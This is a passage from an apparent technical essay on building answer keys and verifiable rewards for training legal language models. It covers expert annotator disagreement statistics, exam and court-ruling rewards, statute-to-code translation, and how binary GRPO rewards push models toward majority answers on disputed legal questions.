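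The second annotator was more generous, answering yes to 67% of pairs compared with the first's 50%. At those rates, kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.66 even if the second annotator had accepted every pair the first did. A third lawyer decided the 339 disputed pairs and answered no to 314 of them. The published percentages imply that this lawyer rejected about 240 of the 256 pairs that only the second annotator had accepted, and about 74 of the 83 that only the first had accepted. The third lawyer was therefore stricter on the disputed pairs than either annotator. More than half of the 565 "no" entries in the final key rest on a two-to-one vote.

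The pairs were also hard by design. Floro and colleagues started with 40,566 candidates, had OpenAI's o3 model screen them, and chose the 1,015 from the 4,206 that o3 had accepted. The same lawyers also labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected. The first annotator said no to all of them and the second to 98. If the two lawyers agreed on 67% of all accepted candidates and 98% of all rejected ones, they would agree on about 95% of the full pool. This is a rough figure, since neither sample was drawn purely at random. Agreement between the same two people on the same task can therefore vary widely with the choice of questions.

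Kappa is exactly zero on the 100 easy pairs, even though the two annotators agreed on 98% of them. One annotator always said no and the other nearly always did, so chance agreement is also 98%. A low kappa can therefore mean either that experts are divided or that nearly every item has the same answer. Readers can't tell which from kappa alone, so the table of answers should always accompany it.

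The annotators were judging what a court had done in a passage of text, so none of this measures how often French lawyers disagree about who should win. Their task was arguably easier than deciding the case, though a short passage leaves out context that the court had.

### Where the models went wrong

Floro and colleagues also tested whether language models make their mistakes on the pairs the lawyers disagreed on. Their best system combined four models and wrongly answered yes to 66 pairs. The lawyers had disagreed on 45 of these, or about two-thirds.

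That fraction overstates the link. Disputed pairs make up 314 of the 565 with "no" as their final answer, so 56% of the wrong "yes" answers would have fallen on them even if the lawyers' disagreement had made no difference. Error rates are a fairer comparison, and the system was wrong on 14.3% of the disputed "no" pairs and 8.4% of the agreed ones, or 1.7 times as often. Seven of the nine individual classifiers showed a statistically significant difference in the same direction, as did two further models of different designs, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one system. The evidence on wrong "no" answers is much weaker, because only 25 disputed pairs had "yes" as their final answer.

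The system's confidence was also less reliable on the disputed pairs, where its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.15 on the agreed ones. It stayed confident on questions that had split trained lawyers. Some of its apparent errors may be defensible readings that the third lawyer happened to reject. Floro and colleagues say their data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the disputed passages could be difficult in some other way they didn't measure.

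### Agreement on marks and ratings

Kappa suits yes-or-no labels, but many legal tasks are graded with marks. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for language models built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, including 2,841 questions that call for a written answer. The marks three legal experts gave to such answers had a correlation of 0.70.

A correlation measures whether graders' marks rise and fall together, not how generous each grader is. If one grader gives three answers 50, 60 and 70 and another gives them 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is 1, even though the second grader's marks are all 20 points lower. With a pass mark of 55, the first grader passes two answers and the second passes none. A correlation of 0.70 means that one expert's marks account for about half of the variation in another's (0.70² = 0.49). That may be enough to rank models over hundreds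 of answers, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a single answer deserves a reward.

The exam questions also come with a professor's model answer. Experts who grade against that answer can agree on how closely a student followed it, even if many lawyers would have reached a different conclusion. High agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that the question had one right answer.

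Krippendorff's alpha is a more flexible relative of kappa. It works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a large difference as worse than a small one. The formula is

α = 1 − D / E,

where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random among the items. In the usual version for numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

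For the French labels, alpha is 0.31, slightly below the kappa of 0.33, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own yes rate, while alpha pools the rates. If one lawyer says yes more often than the other, alpha counts that difference as disagreement, while kappa partly adjusts for it. Alpha is the better choice for an answer key, since a question's entry shouldn't depend on whether a generous or a strict lawyer labeled it.

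AIReg-Bench (2025) tests whether language models can judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act. Legal experts rated descriptions of AI systems for the benchmark, with an alpha of 0.651, meaning that their disagreement was about 35% of what randomly shuffled ratings would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, so 0.651 falls just below the lower threshold. It may still be respectable, because the AI Act is a young law with few rulings.

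The figures 0.33, 0.70 and 0.651 come from different formulas, and the French items had been filtered for difficulty, so these numbers do not show that exam graders agree most. To compare fields of law, a researcher would need to give similar questions to similar experts and report the same measure for each field.

### Why two experts give different answers

None of these measures distinguishes careless mistakes from principled disagreements about the law. A developer building an answer key has to separate the two, because a mistake should be corrected, but a question on which good lawyers disagree may not belong in the key.

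Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to detect. Careless annotators contradict themselves when they see the same item again a few weeks later, and they get obvious items wrong. The two lawyers differed on only two of the 100 easy French pairs, so inattention can explain very little of the 33% disagreement on the hard pairs.

Experts usually discover errors of law or fact when they exchange reasons. A lawyer who has overlooked an amendment, for example, will normally change the answer once someone points it out. But this method relies on people giving their real reasons, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave real judges versions of a case that varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would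 matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges affirmed the decision against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

Anyone comparing those opinions would have seen what looked like a reasonable disagreement about a weak precedent, and only an experiment revealed the other cause. Both outcomes may still have been defensible, since a judge can reach a legally acceptable result for a bad reason.

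The choice of experts also matters. In Spamann and Klöhn (2024), *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same case. The judges' decisions followed sympathy for the defendant and not the law, while the students' decisions followed the law and not sympathy. The students may therefore have been the better annotators for an answer key that is supposed to state the law, although the judges were better for predicting what a court will do.

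Vague instructions tend to produce disagreement that runs mostly in one direction. In 256 of the 339 disputes in the French study, the second annotator said yes and the first said no, which suggests that they had different ideas of what counts as applying a rule. According to the third lawyer, 43% of the disputed passages only described facts or a party's claims. Clearer instructions with a few worked examples might have removed many of these disputes. But the line between finding a fact and applying a rule is contested in law, so an instruction that draws it precisely would raise kappa by choosing a side for the annotators, while lawyers who hadn't read the instruction would still disagree.

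Experts sometimes disagree because the question leaves out facts they need. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, had people predict verdicts from descriptions of the facts, and found that the descriptions weren't enough for accurate answers, whether or not the person had a legal background. Two lawyers who fill the same gap with different assumptions will disagree even if they interpret the law identically. Adding the missing facts, or asking annotators to write down their assumptions, should show when this is the cause.

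Reasonable disagreement is what remains after all these checks. In one of the French cases, a lender had produced only a copy of a credit offer, and the court described it as merely a beginning of written proof, an expression also used in Article 1361 of the Civil Code. The second annotator answered that the court had applied the article. The first disagreed, because consumer credit falls under a separate code with its own rules of proof, and the third lawyer sided with the first. The second annotator may have forgotten about the consumer code, which would be an error that a reminder would fix, or may have known about it and still thought the court had borrowed the general rule, which would be a reasonable disagreement. The labels would be the same in both cases, so the developer would have to ask the annotator.

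### How much of an answer key is wrong or arbitrary

Suppose each of the French questions has a single right answer. Whenever two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. The annotators disagreed on 33.4% of the questions, which puts their average error rate at 16.7% or more, since they may also have agreed on some wrong answers. If each annotator errs independently at the same rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of questions, and setting this equal to 0.334 gives an error rate of about 21%. A majority vote among three such annotators would be wrong on about 12% of questions.

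Suppose instead that all the disputed questions were open. A third of the key would then be arbitrary, though not wrong, because another qualified lawyer could have given the opposite answers. Extra votes would be much less useful here. If lawyers in general split 60–40 on a question, a panel of three chosen at random will return the minority's answer 35% of the time. A larger panel would find the majority's answer more reliably, but that would not make the minority's answer any less defensible.

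The French key probably lies between these two pictures, and the figures for less selective sets of questions are much lower. The full pool of candidate pairs has an estimated 5% disagreement, so its minimum error rate would be under 3%. If 90% of the D.C. Circuit's cases really are easy and 1% of its decisions are clear errors, a key copied from those decisions would be arbitrary in about 10% of entries and wrong in 1%. In a key copied from the published appeals that Cohen and Dehejia studied, at least 13% of entries would depend on which panel heard the case. A developer can therefore expect anything from a few percent of bad entries in a set of routine questions to a third in a set filtered for difficulty. Because GRPO increasingly favours divisive questions during training, the higher figures may be more relevant in its later stages.

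Deleting every question on which two annotators disagree removes only some of the disputed questions. If lawyers split 60–40 on a question, two chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so about half of such questions would stay in the key and appear settled. Requiring five lawyers to agree would cut this to about 9%, at more than twice the cost. Deletion can also skew the remaining answers. Removing the disputed French pairs would eliminate more than half of the "no" entries but only 25 of the 450 "yes" entries, and a model could then score 63% by answering yes to everything.

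## Checking legal answers against exam keys, court rulings and formal rules

Having five lawyers answer every training question separately is expensive, so developers of legal models have mostly used existing answers, such as official exam keys and the outcomes in court records. A more ambitious idea is to translate a statute into a computer program and use the program to compute the answer.

### Exam questions

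China's national judicial exam suits this kind of training because a program can check a multiple-choice answer as easily as a sum. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, took 26,365 questions from a public collection called JEC-QA and another 1,700 from the exams of 2015 to 2021, and kept 800 of the latter for testing. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It first learned to imitate about 17,000 worked answers, mostly from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and then went through GRPO training on 8,000 questions with the reward

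R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × validity.

The accuracy reward is binary and depends on whether the answer matches the official one. The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and the answer appear in the right places. For validity, another language model scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2. A response with sound reasoning but the wrong option can earn at most 0.3 out of 1.2. It probably earns less, because the grading model also compares the reasoning with the official answer.

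Accuracy on the 800 test questions rose from 29.9% to 39.5%. Imitation alone reached 33.3% and reinforcement learning alone 35.6%. Nearly half of the questions have several correct options, and the model must select all of them and no others. It did so on only 23% of these questions, though it often got most of the options right. A response that finds three of four correct options earns the same accuracy reward as one that finds none.

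The answer key also shaped the reasoning that the model imitated. Cai and colleagues discarded every DeepSeek-R1 response that didn't match the official answer. For a tenth of those failures, they gave the official answer to another model and asked it to write the supporting analysis without just working backwards. This is harmless if the official answer is right, but on a disputed question it would produce a confident argument for whichever side the examiners took.

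Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, combined exam questions with CAIL2018, a collection of Chinese criminal cases, and used 6,981 examples for reinforcement learning. Their reward for a correct answer depends on how much the working raises the model's own confidence in it:

R = format + correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ).

ΔQ is the average raw score, or logit, that the model assigns to the words of its answer after the working, minus the average without it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the working makes no difference, a fully correct answer earns 0.5 for this part. The answer earns 0.73 if the working raises the score by 5, and 0.27 if the working lowers it by 5. A wrong answer earns nothing for this part, however confident the model is.

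A 14-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 64.2 to 72.2 on the types of task it was trained on, and from 81.0 to 82.9 on other legal tests. The largest gain was in predicting court sentences, where accuracy rose from 42.6% to 67.1%, but only to 56.2% without the confidence factor.

Sentencing is also where the law most obviously allows a range of outcomes. If a statute allows anything from one to three years, no single sentence is correct, so the model probably improved by learning what courts usually impose.

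Dai and colleagues report that logits rose during training and treat this as growing confidence. That doesn't show whether the model is calibrated.

### Written answers with a single reference

In *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about 35 Thai financial laws in ordinary prose and cite the relevant sections. A program can check the citations exactly against a list. If a response cites a section that wasn't in the documents supplied, its entire reward is zero.

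The prose is harder to check. One version of the reward measured the response's similarity to a reference answer by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Another used a large language model to judge whether the response covered the reference answer and whether it contradicted it.

On questions like those in training, the similarity reward raised one model's citation score from 0.36 to 0.68 (1 is perfect), close to the 0.71 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a harder set based on rulings by Thailand's Revenue Department, the same model's citation score rose only from 0.13 to 0.21. Its consistency with the reference answers fell from 0.55 to 0.49, but that is about the size of the variation between runs, so it may be noise. A second model's citation score on the tax rulings fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

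One of the tax questions asks whether a state agency must pay stamp duty on a research funding agreement. The reference answer says it must, because the agreement counts as a contract for work and the agency's activities are commercial. The model trained with the similarity reward answered that the agency was exempt. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that similarity tracked the judge model's scores on the ordinary questions but not on the tax rulings. They suspect that the similarity reward gives too little weight to intermediate steps, such as classifying the contract. A simpler problem may be that "exempt" and "not exempt" can appear in otherwise nearly identical answers.

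The source of the reference answers also matters. A Revenue Department ruling gives the tax authority's view of the law, and the authority is one side of any tax dispute. A model that matched these rulings perfectly would give taxpayers that view even where a court might well disagree.

Checking only the citations avoids this problem, but the model learns less. Without a reward for the prose, one model's citation score still rose from 0.43 to 0.67, but its answers covered slightly less of the reference than before training.

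A developer can also do without a reference answer by having the model choose between two responses. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used about 20,000 pairs of responses from existing datasets, with one response in each pair marked as better. They showed the model both responses in random order and gave it a reward of 1 for picking the better one. They hoped that learning to recognise good writing would also make the model write better. Across seven tests of chat, creative writing and following instructions, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 40.8 with this method, compared with 37.5 after training with a reward model. A model with no earlier training in step-by-step reasoning gained only 0.5 points. Training on choices alone made the responses very short, so the researchers added a small amount of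 ordinary reward-model training.

None of the seven tests covered law. Whether the method would suit law depends on the pairs of answers used. If two memos reach opposite but defensible conclusions, the key records which one somebody preferred, and the reward is verifiable only in that a program can check whether the model chose the same memo. But if one memo relies on a repealed statute, nearly every lawyer would pick the other, and a developer could produce many such pairs by planting errors in good memos. Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs that the model already judged correctly more than 85% of the time. In law, that filter would tend to remove the pairs with planted errors first and leave the arguable ones.

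None of these four studies measured calibration or reported separate results for questions that experts disagree on. This matters least for the exams, since examiners have good reason to avoid questions that a failed candidate could contest. An exam key is therefore probably accurate for most questions, but a high score against it is weak evidence of how a model handles disputed questions.

### Which court's ruling to use

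Court records contain many disputed questions, but a case may have more than one ruling. Steging and Zbiegień use the term "label indeterminacy" for outcomes that an appeal or a settlement could have changed. They tested how much this matters at the European Court of Human Rights. A seven-judge Chamber hears most of the court's cases. A few go on to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which makes the final ruling and sometimes reaches the opposite result.

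Steging and Zbiegień collected 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases from 1968 to 2023 on the right to a fair trial. They trained a model on cases decided before 2015 to predict from the facts whether the court found a violation, and tested it on later cases. Because they treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as the truth, the thousands of Chamber cases that the Grand Chamber never heard had no known true label.

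They compared nine ways of handling those cases. For each one, they trained seven models, each on a different sample with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded outcomes, multiplied by 100. Perfect predictions score 100, guessing scores about 0, and predictions that tend to be wrong score below 0. The table gives the average over the seven models, with the standard deviation in brackets.

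| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Score on 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's ruling | −4.67 (6.10) | 14.43 (2.61) |
| Leave them out | 18.74 (19.96) | 0.14 (2.95) |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 23.11 (17.36) | 1.23 (6.78) |
| Copy the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 5.49 (10.97) | 9.10 (6.60) |
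| Use each judge's vote as a separate example | −5.86 (14.71) | 16.17 (4.35) |
| Average the seven votes | 1.89 (17.31) | 14.47 (3.93) |
| Violation if any judge voted for one | 1.42 (19.20) | 11.58 (5.52) |
| No violation if any judge voted against one | 3.86 (16.55) | 14.37 (3.06) |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 1.29 (13.40) | 15.15 (3.71) |

Most researchers who predict judgments keep the lower court's ruling as the label. Here, models trained that way had a modest score of 14.43 on Chamber cases but could not predict Grand Chamber rulings. Leaving the Chamber cases out of training reversed this pattern, even though it cut each training sample from 1,376 cases to 116. A developer who trained and tested only on Chamber rulings would not discover that the model was useless for predicting the higher court's decisions.

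The Grand Chamber results are very uncertain, however. With 34 test cases, random guessing typically scores about 17 points away from zero (100/√33), so even 23.11 could be luck. Averaging the votes and using each vote as a separate example, at one-seventh of the usual weight, are nearly equivalent ways to train the model, yet their scores differ by almost eight points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. On the 871 Chamber cases, guessing would usually score within three or four points of zero, so scores around 15 reflect some real skill, though not much.

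The differences between methods are more striking in single cases. For one case, the models trained with the any-judge-for-violation rule put the probability of a violation at 0.93 on average, while the models trained only on unanimous cases put it at 0.02. Another case had an equally large gap between two methods. Steging and Zbiegień examined both cases and found no clear reason for either gap.

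Averaging the votes preserves how close a case was, since a 4–3 decision becomes a label of 0.57 instead of a plain yes. This test couldn't detect that advantage because the Matthews coefficient first converts every prediction to yes or no. Keeping only unanimous cases removes the close ones, along with anything the model could have learned from them.

The experiment used ordinary supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, and an older kind of model that could read only 4,096 tokens. More than half of the Grand Chamber cases were longer than that and had to be truncated. A current model would surely score higher, but someone would still have to decide which court it should agree with. None of the nine methods can settle that, because each depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

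### Turning a statute into a program

For some questions, the answer could come from the statute itself rather than from a court. Tax and benefit rules are largely arithmetic, and governments already run software that applies them. *Catala* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, introduced a programming language for such rules. Each paragraph of the statute gets its own code, so a lawyer can compare the two. They used the language for sections of the US tax code and for French family benefits, and in the French case they found an error in the government's software.

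Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, and Catala follows that pattern. For example, a statute might require a landlord to give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, but no notice in an emergency and 48 hours' notice if the tenant works nights. The program checks the exceptions first and, if exactly one applies, returns that exception's result. If none applies, it checks whether the general rule covers the situation.

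| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine visit to a home | 24 hours |
| Burst pipe in a home | no notice |
| Burst pipe in the home of a tenant who works nights | conflict |
| Routine visit to a shop | gap |

A conflict means two exceptions apply and the statute doesn't rank them. A gap means no rule applies. Heydari and Leowald read a conflict as an ambiguity that somebody must resolve by judgment, and a gap as a hole in the statutory scheme. In either case, a verifier could reward a model for answering "the statute doesn't settle this", an answer that no exam key in the studies above allowed.

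Conflicts and gaps are imperfect signs of an open question, though. Any lawyer would say that the burst pipe takes priority over the tenant's sleep, so the conflict in the table has an obvious answer that the text doesn't state. And if the statute required "reasonable notice" instead of 24 hours, someone would have to enter whether 18 hours was reasonable. The program would then return a definite result, so the uncertainty that Hart placed in the penumbra of a word would never appear as a conflict or a gap.

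Heydari and Leowald propose to train language models with such programs. A language model first translates a statute into λ_law, their extension of Catala that adds obligations, permissions, prohibitions and date calculations. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation for category errors, such as adding a date to a sum of money, and for inputs that produce no result or a conflict. It also uses a solver to test general requirements, such as that nobody owes a negative amount of tax. The solver searches for an input that would break the requirement. If it proves that no such input exists, the requirement holds in every case.

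A translation earns the full reward if it passes the kernel's checks and a set of worked examples from legal commentary, a partial reward if it is well formed but fails some tests, and zero if it isn't well formed. GRPO then compares several translations of the same provision. If two of eight get 1, three get 0.5 and three get 0, the mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so their advantages are 1.44, 0.16 and −1.12 respectively. Training on this group would slightly encourage translations that are well formed but legally wrong. That may be sensible early on, when the model is still learning the language, but less so later.

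This training teaches a model to translate statutes into a program, which then answers the legal questions. The proposal is still theoretical, as Heydari and Leowald say, and they haven't compared such a system with existing legal AI.

Their reward also makes it harder to find open questions by looking for conflicts and gaps. One kernel check requires a program to have no conflicts and to produce a result for every input. If the statute itself contains a conflict, a faithful translation may fail this check, while one with an invented priority between the exceptions will pass. A developer could fix this by including worked examples whose expected result is "conflict", but someone would first have to find the conflicts.

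### What the kernel guarantees

Heydari and Leowald promise that the result of a calculation follows from the rules in the program. Their example is the German law on time limits. If a letter that starts a one-month period arrives on 31 January 2026, the period would end on 31 February, which doesn't exist, so the law moves the end to the last day of the month, 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline becomes Monday, 2 March. Lawyers often get such calculations wrong, and Heydari and Leowald cite an insurer's figure that missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims.

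The solver can prove that the deadline never falls before the event that triggers it. But a program that always added one day too many would also satisfy that requirement. The worked examples have to catch such errors, so the result is only as reliable as the examples, despite the proof.

For questions that call for judgment, the guarantee is much weaker. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and courts use five factors to decide whether an activity affects that commerce enough for Congress to regulate it, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to commerce is too remote. In λ_law, the model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and write a justification. The kernel checks that all five entries are present, in the right order and consistent with each other, but it can't check whether the activity is economic.

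Two analyses that reach opposite conclusions can therefore earn the same reward. This is an advantage on a disputed question, because the training doesn't push the model toward either side. But an analysis with five weak justifications also earns the same reward as one with five good ones. The check would catch omitted factors, which students do sometimes forget, but a client also needs a lawyer's reasoning about each factor to be sound.

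Even the structure can be disputed. One of the kernel's proposed rules is that if an activity isn't economic, the law is invalid regardless of the other factors. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it didn't need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. A model that followed the Court's more cautious position could fail the check.

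### Whether translation is already interpretation

The *Morrison* example illustrates the main objection to using formal rules as an answer key. Code has to be precise where a statute may not be, so whoever writes the code must choose a reading. The kernel then checks every answer against that reading, including answers from people who read the statute differently.

Even date calculations can be ambiguous. German law specifies what to do when a calculation lands on 31 February, but other laws may not, so a programmer must choose between 28 February and 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a tool for Catala that tries to prove whether this choice can affect the result. If it can't, the programmer can safely ignore the ambiguity. Otherwise, the tool has found an open question in the statute without a lawyer's help.

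*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system that translates Chinese criminal law into constraints for a solver. L4L uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with no reinforcement learning. One agent extracts the facts as a prosecutor would and another as a defence lawyer would, and the solver works out which provisions apply. The researchers tested the translated statutes on real cases and revised them when the results differed too much from the courts' decisions. So if courts have been reading a provision too broadly, the translation will tend to be too broad as well.

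The published procedure for choosing a sentencing clause also checks the clauses from most to least severe and stops at the first one that fits the facts, so if two clauses fit, the defendant gets the harsher one. There may be good reasons for this order, but it is a rule of interpretation that a defence lawyer would want to contest.

L4L did slightly better than GPT-5.2 alone, scoring 79.0 rather than 75.5 out of 100 at identifying the specific criminal provisions in a large set of cases, with an average sentencing error of 8.3 months rather than 8.8. The solver also depends on the facts it receives. In the worked example, the case summary mentions 10 grams of MDMA, but both agents record a net weight of 6 grams. Both amounts fall below the 20-gram threshold, so the result is the same, but the solver couldn't detect a discrepancy that did change the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge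 that the system assumes each rule has one definite reading and can't fully capture deliberately ambiguous provisions.

Heydari and Leowald accept that a wrong translation of the statute into code will lead the kernel to certify wrong answers. They offer three safeguards. Worked examples from commentaries will expose a translation that disagrees with them, a test generator can look for unusual cases that human reviewers would miss, and experts can review the code next to the statute, paragraph by paragraph. They add that ordinary chatbots must interpret the statute too, and can also miscalculate or invent sources.

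The safeguards should work well against mistakes. *CUTECat* (2024), which describes the test generator, calls translating law into code error-prone and reports generating hundreds of thousands of distinct test cases in under seven hours of computing time. But a generated test case is only a set of facts, and someone still has to say what the law requires for them. *Law And Order* (2026) uses test cases that give the expected value of every cell in a tax form and corrects the code until its output matches. This test is demanding, but the expected values come from someone's reading of the tax code. A commentary is also one scholar's view, so where commentators disagree, whoever chooses the examples has to favor one view over another.

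*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tries to avoid this circularity. It points out that earlier studies compared their programs with official software, a calculator, other translations, or a single official outcome. It instead tests a reading of a contested provision against independent records of which Korean companies had the legal status of small and medium-sized businesses. Such records are good evidence of how officials apply the provision, although officials can also be wrong about the law.

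The comparison with chatbots is less convincing, because a chatbot can present two plausible readings of a provision, whereas the program must use one. Heydari and Leowald make a better point when they argue that the program's choice is visible, since a lawyer who disagrees with it can find the line of code responsible, which nobody can do with a chatbot's parameters.

Heydari and Leowald also expect precedent to let programs handle more questions, but a case in one of their footnotes is a reason for some caution. In 1992, a federal appeals court held that a floating construction platform wasn't a "vessel". The same court later relied on that ruling to decide that a dredge wasn't one either, and the Supreme Court reversed the dredge decision in 2005. A program based on the 1992 ruling would have marked the wrong answer about the dredge as correct.

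A developer could use disagreement between translations to find ambiguous provisions as well as errors. Heydari and Leowald mention research outside law in which several language models translate the same text and a solver checks whether the translations are equivalent, using differences to catch errors. In law, a difference that remains after expert review may instead mean that the provision has two defensible readings, and the solver can produce an example case in which the readings lead to different results.

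### When neither side can be proved

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *VeriLogic* why a question can't be classed as open just because a program has tried and failed to prove each side's case. They trained models on non-legal logic puzzles in which a statement may be true, false or unknown given some premises. For each puzzle, the model makes three arguments, that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it. The proof checker Lean checks the first two.

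With Γ for the premises and P for the statement, the answer is "unknown" when

Γ ⊬ P and Γ ⊬ ¬P,

meaning that no proof of P exists and no proof of its opposite exists either. A failed attempt shows only that this particular proof was wrong or incomplete. In their experiments, the share of successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4% as the model received error messages and tried again. Those extra statements had been provable all along, and a developer who gave up after the first attempt might have classed them as open.

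For this reason, VeriLogic's proof checker, which verifies the settled answers, gives no reward for "unknown". The model gets credit for that answer only if the answer key also says "unknown". For datasets without that label, a stronger language model helped decide which puzzles should get it.

With VeriLogic, one model reached an average accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 94.7% for the best competing method. In a control experiment, ordinary GRPO with correct rewards raised accuracy from 90.0% to 92.7%, but GRPO with random rewards also raised it to 91.9%, which makes it harder to attribute such gains to the answer key. The legal studies above didn't compare their rewards with random ones, so some of their improvement may also have had little to do with the answer key.

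A solver can sometimes show that premises leave a question open. Suppose it finds two scenarios consistent with every premise, one in which the landlord broke the lease and one in which the landlord kept to it. Then neither conclusion can be proved from the premises. But this result applies only to the premises as translated. If the translator had omitted a section that defines reasonable notice as 24 hours, the solver would find the same two scenarios and report an open question, even though 18 hours' notice was clearly too short.

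## What a right-or-wrong reward teaches when experts are split

Suppose the statute doesn't define reasonable notice. Of the lawyers qualified to advise the tenant, 60% think 18 hours was too short (answer A) and 40% think it was enough (answer B). They all know the same facts and cases, and both answers are defensible. A developer who wants to train on this question with a binary reward still has to enter A or B in the answer key.

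### What each way of answering earns

The developer could ask one lawyer chosen at random, or poll many lawyers and enter the majority's answer. The model's average reward is then:

| What the model does | Key from one random lawyer | Key from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0.60 | 1 |
| Answers A 60% of the time and B 40% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Always answers B | 0.40 | 0 |
| Says that lawyers are split | 0 | 0 |

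If the model answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward under the random lawyer's key is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The expected reward rises steadily as the model answers A more often, so the model earns the most by answering A every time. It earns less by choosing each answer as often as the lawyers do, and nothing by accurately reporting that they are split. Always answering A maximizes reward whether the lawyers favor A by 51–49 or by 99–1.

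In practice the developer asks the lawyer once and stores the answer. If that lawyer belongs to the 40%, training on this question pushes the model toward B. The middle column gives averages over many similar questions, where the model can't tell which kind of lawyer wrote each stored answer. A model that sees the same questions many times may memorise some of the B answers, but on a new lease A is still more likely to match the lawyer's answer.

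Ordinary supervised training on the same answer keys would raise the probability of the recorded answer directly. If lawyers split 60–40 and the model gives the majority answer with probability q, the average loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model would learn to give each answer about as often as lawyers do. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that this kind of training makes models calibrated under fairly general conditions, and predicts that reinforcement learning can break the calibration.

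### One group of eight answers

Suppose the model starts out answering much as lawyers do, and a GRPO group of eight contains five A answers and three B answers. If A is marked correct, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √15/8 ≈ 0.484. Each A answer gets an advantage of 0.375/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each B answer gets −0.625/0.484 ≈ −1.29. The advantage applies to every token in an answer, so training also discourages any good arguments for the landlord in the B answers.

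When a question splits the model about as it splits lawyers, the standard deviation of the rewards is close to its maximum of 0.5, and the update is nearly the largest possible. Later, when a group has only one B answer left, that answer's advantage is −2.65, and the reward keeps pushing the model away from B until all eight answers agree.

If a lawyer from the minority wrote the key, the signs flip, so the A answers get −0.77 and the B answers get +1.29. Over many such questions, with A in 60% of the keys, the average advantage is about +0.15 for A and −0.26 for B. These averages have the same signs as the advantages under a majority key but are a fifth as large.

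Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove a more general result for an idealised version of GRPO. They take the chance that the verifier rewards a good answer and subtract the chance that it rewards a bad one. If the difference, J, is above zero, the share of bad answers shrinks toward zero, and a less reliable verifier only makes this slower. If J is below zero, the bad answers take over. When they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. With A as the "good" answer, the lease has J = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. (Their verifier errs separately on each answer, while a stored key treats the whole group alike. This changes the speed but not the direction.)

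This helps a developer whose mathematics problems include some wrong labels, because training can still recover the right answers. In the lease example, training removes B in the same way, even though B is an answer some experts hold and not a labelling error.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that a real training run reaches the right answer despite bad labels. On AIME problems, models trained with wrong labels showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean labels kept improving. Five newer algorithms performed no better than GRPO on the bad labels. Neither paper gives any reason to expect the model to keep answering B 40% of the time.

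### How far a penalty can hold the model back

Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the answer probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move apart. In the plain form of this method, training maximises

expected reward − β × KL,

where β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

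old probability × exp(R/β),

where R is the answer's expected reward.

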